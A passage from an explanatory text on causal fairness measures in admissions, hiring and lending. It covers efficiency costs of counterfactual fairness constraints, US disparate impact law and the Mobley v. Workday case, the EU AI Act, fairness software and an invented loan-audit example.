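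A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college has room for another policy that every member prefers, whatever their λ. A policy that isn't strongly dominated must set a cut-off for each group on the likelihood of graduating. Otherwise, the college would reject one applicant and admit another from the same group who is less likely to graduate, and swapping them would produce more graduates without changing diversity.

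### What the constrained policies give up

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, a third of them disadvantaged, using the causal graph from the earlier admissions example. For each of five causal criteria, they found the policy with the highest utility at λ = 0.25 among those that satisfied the criterion. All five policies were strongly dominated, meaning that for each one, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more diversity.

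Counterfactual fairness had the most drastic effect. The best policy that satisfied it was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of admission. The best policy that removed only the influence of race through opportunity and test scores was the same lottery. The table compares the lottery with admitting the top half of each group by test score. The graduation figures are approximate calculations from the simulation's published equations.

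| | Lottery | Top half of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged students admitted | 16,667 | 16,667 |
| Admitted students who graduate | about 30,800 | about 38,500 |

The lottery gives up about 7,700 graduates and gains no diversity in return.

Counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness let the college use test scores, but they make the college reject some applicants while admitting others in the same group who are less likely to graduate.

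Suppose a college uses one cut-off for everybody, and the disadvantaged applicants it rejects would have had a 35 percent chance of graduating on average if admitted, compared with 45 percent for the other rejected applicants. To satisfy counterfactual predictive parity, the college must equalise these averages by rejecting more of the stronger disadvantaged applicants or admitting more of the weaker applicants from the other group. It ends up with less diversity and fewer graduates than if it had considered only graduation.

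### Why the conflict is almost unavoidable

With two groups, an efficient policy has two cut-offs. The college has a fixed number of places to fill, so if it lowers one cut-off it must raise the other, and choosing one therefore determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the two groups to have equal admission rates both among applicants who would graduate and among those who would not. The college can choose its cut-offs to meet one of these conditions, but the other will then hold only by coincidence.

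Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that such coincidences almost never happen, meaning that a randomly drawn case has zero probability of being an exception, as in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. They prove similar results for principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. Predictive parity adds only one condition, so an efficient policy can sometimes satisfy it. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that no efficient policy can do so if graduation chances in both groups follow beta distributions, a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1, with the same spread parameter and a lower average for the disadvantaged group.

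The main theorem assumes that committee members rank applicants within each group in the same order and that large numbers of applicants do not tie in utility. In the paper's counterexample, half the applicants tie. The college can draw lots among them with different odds for different kinds of applicant, which gives it enough freedom to satisfy both conditions of counterfactual equalized odds.

### When counterfactual fairness requires a lottery

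A separate theorem explains the 50 percent lottery. Suppose test scores are low, middle or high, and the applicants with the best chance of admission are high scorers in group 0, at 90 percent. Counterfactual fairness requires that if one of them had belonged to group 1, her chance would still have been 90 percent on average. She might have had any of the three scores in group 1, and none of them gives a chance above 90 percent. The average can therefore be 90 percent only if all three scores give a 90 percent chance, so everyone in group 1 has that chance.

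If a low scorer in group 0 had been in group 1, he would have had a 90 percent chance of getting a place whatever his score, so he must have the same chance in reality. Everyone therefore has an equal chance, which can be at most 50 percent because there are places for only half the applicants.

The proof assumes that the college decides using only recorded features, and that every applicant would have had some chance of getting any score had they belonged to the other group. If the records also include something that race does not affect, such as age, the college may select applicants by age but still not by test score, which people who want a fair admissions policy are unlikely to intend.

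The argument fails if race changes everyone's score by exactly the same amount. Each applicant then has only one possible score in the other group, and the college can set cut-offs that differ by that amount. In the earlier example with two bell curves, this happens when ρ = 1, while any ρ strictly between −1 and 1 leads to a lottery. The records are the same for every ρ, so the college cannot use them to determine whether counterfactual fairness allows it to select on merit. The argument also fails if ability can be recovered from the records, as Generali Lince and colleagues assume, because the college can then select on ability.

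### Is the utility the right one?

The college's utility fully counts a student who would have graduated from another college anyway. In the simulation, admission makes the most difference to applicants with middling preparation. By the published equations, the lottery adds about 4,300 graduates who would not otherwise have graduated, while admitting the top half of each group adds about 3,900. Some other policy would beat the lottery on this measure too, so the theorem still holds. But committee members who used different measures would disagree on how to rank applicants within a group, so there would be fewer policies that every member considered worse than some alternative.

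The better policy may also be unlawful, because taking the top half of each group means using different cut-offs for different races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions in 2023.

The theorems concern exact equality, whereas a real rule would probably allow a margin. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the spirit of the criticism also applies to approximate constraints, but the size of the loss then depends on the margin. Suppose an applicant's chance of admission may differ by up to 5 percentage points between the actual and counterfactual cases, and the strongest applicants would have had a 20 percent chance of a low score in the other group. Low scorers in that group can then have a chance of admission up to 25 points lower than the strongest applicants, because 20 percent of 25 is 5. This allows only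 a little selection. Margins also have a drawback, which is that even a tiny gap in probabilities can hide an arbitrarily large difference in utility, as *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) proves.

### Fairness as a right

The utility also gives no value to how the college reaches its decisions. Someone who believes that applicants have a right not to lose a place because of their race may accept fewer graduates to protect that right. The theorem doesn't refute this view, because it applies only to people who care about graduation and diversity. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* connects fairness measures to their roots in egalitarian thought and to the standards that justify using them in different contexts. Such a right seems easier to defend as a reason not to use race directly than as a reason to ignore how well prepared applicants are.

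Another reply draws on Silva's distinction between predicting and deciding. A coin flip satisfies counterfactual fairness, but the definition does not recommend flipping a coin. He adds that the definition applies to one person at a time and was not designed to handle competition for limited places. This is a fair answer to the charge that the definition recommends a lottery. However, the proof also applies to a prediction based only on recorded features, so under the theorem's conditions every applicant would get the same prediction.

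*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes several methods that avoid this by using a person's counterfactual features as well as their actual ones. For the girl who has 45 marks and would have had 60 as a boy, a school could use the average, 52.5, which would be the same if she were a boy. To calculate it, the school would have to know how many marks she would have had as a boy.

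A college can also use a causal measure as evidence without making it a constraint. If it finds that many admissions depend on coaching, it could pay for coaching. Nilforoshan and colleagues want colleges to choose policies by their expected results, which also requires causal inference, because the college must estimate Y(1) despite hidden confounding and missing outcomes.

### Putting a price on each causal path

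Later work has tried to measure what fairness costs. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, calculate how much accuracy a predictor loses when it removes the effect of group membership along each causal path. They then divide the reduction in the gap between groups by that loss. The following linear model resembles theirs, with invented numbers, two groups of equal size and noise terms with a variance of 1:

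```
M = A + noise
Y = 2A + 2M + noise
```

| Predictor | Effects removed | Gap between groups | Extra mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A + 2M | None | 4 | 0 |
| 1 + 2M | Direct | 2 | 1 |
| 2 for everyone | Direct and indirect | 0 | 8 |

Removing the direct effect closes half the gap and raises the expected loss by 1. Removing the indirect effect as well closes the rest but adds another 7, because M also carries information about individuals that is unrelated to their group. If we require only the total effect to be zero, we can use 2M − 2A + 2, which keeps that information and raises the original expected loss by 4. But this predictor has a direct effect of −2 that cancels an indirect effect of +2, so someone who objects to any direct use of A would reject it.

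Plečko and Bareinboim find that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension when fairness is defined causally. They acknowledge that other researchers have found negligible trade-offs in practice. Those studies often used equalized odds or calibration, which a perfect predictor satisfies, so enforcing them may reduce accuracy only slightly when prediction is already good.

Training methods can run into the same problem as the college. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (2025) trains a model to balance accuracy against counterfactual fairness. If fairness gets all the weight, the model can get a perfect fairness score by giving everyone the same prediction. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) tries to avoid the trade-off by transforming the data to resemble an ideal world in which counterfactual fairness holds.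 But a prediction that fits the ideal world can be wrong in the real one, as it would be for the girl who will fail without a tutor.

Bian and colleagues consider the policies that cannot make either decisions or outcomes fairer without making the other less fair. They choose the one with the highest value instead of imposing a fixed requirement. Using data on motor insurance and a training programme, they report fairer decisions and fairer outcomes for a modest loss of revenue. Someone still has to decide how much revenue to give up, but the method makes that choice explicit.

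### Observational constraints have similar costs

Observational constraints have problems too. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that their proof also covers ordinary equalized odds, which imposes two conditions. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier paper also called *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that equalizing error rates between groups with different risks often means treating some low-risk people as high-risk, or the reverse. Ignoring the protected attribute can also do harm. Women are less likely to commit another violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has adopted separate tools for this reason.

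The number of conditions seems to matter more than whether they are causal. In the college example, admitting the top half of each group is efficient and satisfies demographic parity, an observational criterion with a single condition. Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, found that no efficient policy in the same example satisfies observational predictive parity. They also propose a causal measure called "no-worse-off", which compares each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with the rate if the college did not exist. Many efficient policies score perfectly on it. Under this measure, the college is responsible only for what its own decisions add, so it would not have to make up for opportunities that disadvantaged applicants missed before applying.

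## Choosing a measure in audits, courts and regulation

How much of a disparity an organisation is accountable for is both a legal and a moral question, so auditors and lawyers have to choose a measure that fits the specific question they are addressing.

| Measure | Question it answers | Data needed | Assumptions the data cannot test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, impact ratio | Does the system select each group at the same rate? | Group, decision | None about causes | Blaming the system for a gap that began earlier |
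| Equalized odds, predictive parity | Is the system equally accurate for each group? | Group, prediction, recorded outcome | The record shows the right outcome, and past decisions did not change it | Counting successful help as a false alarm |
| Name swap | Does a signal of group membership change the output? | Access to the system | The signal stands for the group | Missing disadvantages already in the file |
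| Direct and indirect effects | By which routes does group membership affect the decision? | Group, decision, confounders, mediators | The causal graph is right and omits no common cause | Attributing an omitted factor's effect to the group |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would this person's prediction differ in another group? | The same, for each person | Equations that link a person's features in both groups | Treating a result of the equations as a fact about the person |
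| What-if error rates | Is the system equally accurate about what happens without intervention? | Group, features, prediction, past decision, outcome | Exchangeability | Ignoring what officials knew but did not record |
| Principal fairness | Does the decision treat people alike if they would respond to it alike? | The same, with both decisions in every group | Exchangeability for both outcomes, usually monotonicity | Putting people in the wrong stratum |

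The observational measures in the first two rows require the least from an auditor, but they may estimate the wrong quantity. More data would make the estimate of the school's false positive rate for boys more precise, but the rate would still count boys the tutor had helped as false alarms.

What-if measures avoid that mistake, but they depend on assumptions that no one can check from records. An auditor can report both the estimate under exchangeability and the range possible without it, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

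### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main theories. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of their group. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without enough justification.

A disparate treatment claim depends on whether a similar person outside the group would have been treated better. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore connect it with the direct effect of group membership. For a model, the clearest evidence usually comes from swapping the name and comparing the outputs. For past human decisions, an analyst can use *situation testing*, which Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang describe in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*. The analyst finds the people most similar to the complainant in each group and compares how often they got a favourable decision,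 typically treating a gap above 5 percentage points as discrimination. If 12 of the 20 most similar men got an interview and 8 of the 20 most similar women did, the gap is 20 points, though chance could easily produce a gap that size with so few people.

A name swap can show that a model responds to race, but that may not be enough for a claim of intentional discrimination, which also requires intent. A federal court dismissed such claims against the software company Workday in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The job applicant who sued had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the court held that awareness of an effect is not intent.

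*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the stages of a disparate impact case. The plaintiff first identifies a specific practice that has a significant effect on a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that meets its needs with less effect on the group.

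| Legal question | What the comparison changes | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did group membership cause the decision? | The person's perceived group | Name swaps, direct effects, situation testing |
| Is there a disparity? | Nothing | Selection rates, impact ratios |
| Did the practice cause it? | The practice | Gaps with and without the practice |
| Does the job justify the practice? | The decision | How rejected applicants would have performed |
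| Was there a better alternative? | The practice | Predicted gaps and performance under another rule |

Only the first row requires defining what it means to change a person's race or sex. Disparate impact law treats the practice as the cause, and an employer can stop using a practice, so Holland's objection to race as a cause does not apply.

Swapping applicants' names did not change who got an interview at the firm that interviews only people with internships, so an auditor has no evidence of disparate treatment. But the internship rule selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants. A lottery for the same 90 interviews would select about 45 from each group, so the rule causes a 30-point gap compared with a lottery.

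The firm can't easily defend the rule if the applicants it turned away would do the job just as well. If only 40 percent of them would do it well, compared with 80 percent of those with internships, the firm has a stronger defence, and the two sides would then argue about alternatives such as a work test. Either way, someone has to estimate how well people the firm never hired would have done the job.

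### The four-fifths rule and New York's impact ratios

The usual evidence of a disparity is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from federal hiring guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact. The firm's ratio for Black applicants is 30/60, or 0.50.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the impact ratios. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The law does not set a minimum ratio. Its rules require ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, and the combinations can matter a great deal, as in this invented audit:

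| Group | Applicants | Interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 0.83 |
| White women | 100 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 0.60 |

The tool selects 55 percent of men and 48 percent of women, for a ratio of 0.87. The rates for white and Black applicants are also 55 and 48 percent. Both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule, although Black women have a far lower chance of an interview than anyone else.

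For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can understate the gap at a selective employer. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-curve score distributions with the same spread and averages a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55 percent of the higher-scoring group and 45 percent of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If an employer interviews only the top 10 percent of all candidates, it selects 12.2 percent of the higher-scoring group and 7.8 percent of the other, a ratio of 0.64.

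Impact ratios are also poor at detecting some kinds of disparate treatment. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names by 2 points. This is strong evidence that names affected its answers, but the impact ratio is about 0.98 because the model accepted most candidates of both races.

Conversely, a tool can fail an impact ratio test even if it makes no errors. In census data that Barach used, 30.4 percent of men and 10.9 percent of women earned more than $50,000, so a tool that selected exactly those people would have an impact ratio of 0.36. The ratio applies only to the first stage of a disparate impact case. In the later stages, the court considers whether a good reason explains the gap.

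### Federal enforcement in December 2026

In April 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, supported the plaintiff against Workday in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*. It has since stopped pursuing disparate impact cases, a change that Maatman, Brown and Underwood trace in a series of posts that includes *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority (Executive Order 14281), and in September the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations.

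One of those investigations concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver who alleged that delivery quotas left drivers no time for bathroom breaks and that this affected women more than men. Cross sued the EEOC for closing her case. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the suit because she had no standing to challenge the agency's choice of cases, and suggested that she could sue Amazon directly. The judge did not decide whether the new policy was lawful.

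In July 2026, the EEOC voted to propose that employers no longer report workforce demographics (Law360, *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*). In August, the Federal Trade Commission changed its policy on disparate impact (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It argued that pursuing discrimination without specific intent exceeds its authority and in effect makes companies base decisions on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

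None of these steps repeals the underlying statutes. Maatman and colleagues advise employers to keep auditing for disparate impact, because disparate impact is still unlawful under federal and state law and workers can sue over it themselves. Some states are becoming stricter. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

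The change moves much of the work of measurement from the government to private plaintiffs, who often can't get the data.

### The Workday case

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him.

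In the July 2024 order, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims. She held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting candidates. For causation, she relied on the number of rejections, on allegations that the training data were biased, and on the timing of the rejection emails, one of which arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied.

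The early-morning email suggests that software made the decision, but not that race or age affected it. Showing that would require knowing how similar applicants outside Mobley's groups fared. At this stage of a case, though, a plaintiff needs only a plausible inference.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that she saw a question common to all of them, whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on them. Workday argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's case page for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

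Her ruling of June 22, 2026 widened the case in some respects. She allowed claims under California law from applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. She also allowed a disability claim based on proxies, which alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. She dismissed a new claim about discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

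The plaintiffs have had trouble getting evidence. Maatman and colleagues report that in May 2026 another judge let Workday withhold the results of its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday did not control. Workday did have to produce the demographic reports it had filed as an employer, a kind of report the EEOC now proposes to abolish.

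On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If the data contain no ages, the plaintiffs can't yet use them to calculate even an impact ratio for older applicants.

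Workday also points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit. Those who joined mostly failed to get jobs, so their outcomes will look alike whether or not the software made failure more common.

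A better test would use everyone who applied. Suppose the gap in interview rates between younger and older applicants grew from 5 to 12 percentage points at employers that switched the feature on, and from 5 to 6 at the others over the same period. If the gap would otherwise have grown equally at both kinds of employer, the feature added about 6 points. Nobody could verify that assumption, but the lawyers could argue about it using evidence on how the employers differed.

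Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems used for recruitment or for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not specify which fairness measure to use.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. EU equality law already prohibits direct discrimination (roughly, disparate treatment) and indirect discrimination (roughly, disparate impact) in hiring.

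### Software and auditing practice

Analysts can now use existing software to calculate causal measures. Plečko and Bareinboim's R package, faircause, splits a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents a Python package that does the same and also calculates counterfactual fairness and a causal version of error rates. Mahajan trained models on three standard datasets and compared the results.

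| Prediction and groups | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 20.3 points | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Reoffending, Black and white defendants | 32.6 points | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| Law school grades, white and Black students | 0.978 | 0.554 | 0.429 | 0 |

The split shows an auditor that most of the 20-point income gap came from the model's direct use of sex, which the total gap alone would not reveal. But the split is only as reliable as the causal graph behind it. The partial-identification study of the commercial COMPAS scores found no direct effect of race because its graph contained no path from race to the score. Mahajan trained a new model on the COMPAS data and assumed a different graph, so the two results describe different systems under different assumptions.

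The error-rate measure worked less well. To make it identifiable, the package drops mediators such as education from the model. The income model then predicted a low income for everyone, so there were no differences in error rates to explain.

One of Mahajan's results looks wrong. Changing a student's race apparently altered the predicted law school grade by only 0.001, so Mahajan calls that model counterfactually fair and says fairness can differ between individuals and groups. But the analysis assumes no confounders, so the average change for individuals should equal the total effect of race, which is nearly 1. Kusner and colleagues also found that changing race shifted ordinary predictions in data from the same survey. An error in the fitted equations or the code seems more likely than a real difference between individuals and groups, and an auditor could catch it by checking that the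 individual and group results agree.

Barach offers a tool for the more practical problem of choosing which decisions a human should review. It resets a candidate's protected attributes and close proxies to those of the advantaged group, then ranks decisions by how much the score changes. In the census data, reviewing the top 5 percent of decisions would find 55 percent of the people whose rejection the reset reverses, compared with 6 percent if reviewers chose by group alone. This test favors the method, because the same reset both ranks the decisions and defines which candidates were harmed. The results show that the ranking places many of those candidates near the top, but not that it would find most unfair decisions.

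There is little direct evidence about which measures auditors use. Mahajan says causal measures are rare in practice because they are harder to compute and people disagree about the causal graph, but gives no figures. Criscuolo and colleagues found that 70 percent of the 29 research papers they reviewed focused on causal measures. That figure reflects what researchers write about, and the review's search terms included "causal" and "counterfactual". Local Law 144 probably influences working auditors more than this research does, and it requires only selection rates and impact ratios.

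### A lending case

A bank decides on personal loans using a model's score and an interview, and its loan officers can overrule the model. A consumer organisation complains that the bank turns away reliable borrowers in group 1 more often than in group 0. The bank hires an auditor. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

The complaint is about people who would repay, so the auditor needs the approval rate among them. An impact ratio would also count people who would default, and a name swap would test only how the model responds to names.

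| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 700 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 630 | 450 |
| Refused | 300 | 500 |
| Refused but would have repaid (estimate) | 180 | 300 |
| Approval rate among people who would repay | 78% | 60% |

The recorded impact ratio is 500/700, or 0.71, which suggests a problem. But 90 percent of borrowers in each group repaid, so the bank's approvals look equally sound. Neither figure includes the refused applicants who would have repaid. The auditor estimates their number from approved applicants with similar files, 60 percent of whom repaid, and finds a gap of 18 points.

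This estimate assumes exchangeability. That assumption is doubtful because the interviews may have revealed risks that are not in the files, and may have revealed more of them in one group than in the other. The auditor therefore calculates how the gap changes with the largest difference in repayment rates that this hidden information could create.

| Largest hidden difference | Group 0 approval rate | Group 1 approval rate | Gap in points |
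|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 78% | 60% | 18 |
| 10 points | 78 to 81% | 60 to 64% | 13 to 21 |
| 20 points | 78 to 84% | 60 to 69% | 9 to 24 |
| 40 points | 78 to 91% | 60 to 82% | −4 to 31 |

The gap could disappear only if refused applicants in group 1 were at least 34 points less likely to repay than approved applicants with similar files. Even then, the refused applicants in group 0 would have to be no riskier than their files suggest. The auditor asks the loan officers what they learn in interviews and judges that a difference above 20 points is implausible. The report therefore gives a gap of 9 to 24 points, with 18 as the estimate under exchangeability, and discloses what else the result depends on:

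- "Repaid" means that the borrower had missed no payments after two years, which may not predict the rest of the loan.
- The auditor inferred people's groups from names and addresses, because US lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants their race. Some of these guesses will be wrong.
- The figures leave out applicants with a recent bankruptcy. The bank refuses all of them, so the records contain no similar borrowers.
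- The measure takes each person's ability to repay as given, even where earlier discrimination has reduced it.

The auditor cannot tell from the gap alone what caused it, so she next swaps names on the files to test the model and compares how often loan officers overrule it for each group. The bank could also check the 60 percent estimate by lending to a random sample of the applicants it narrowly refused.
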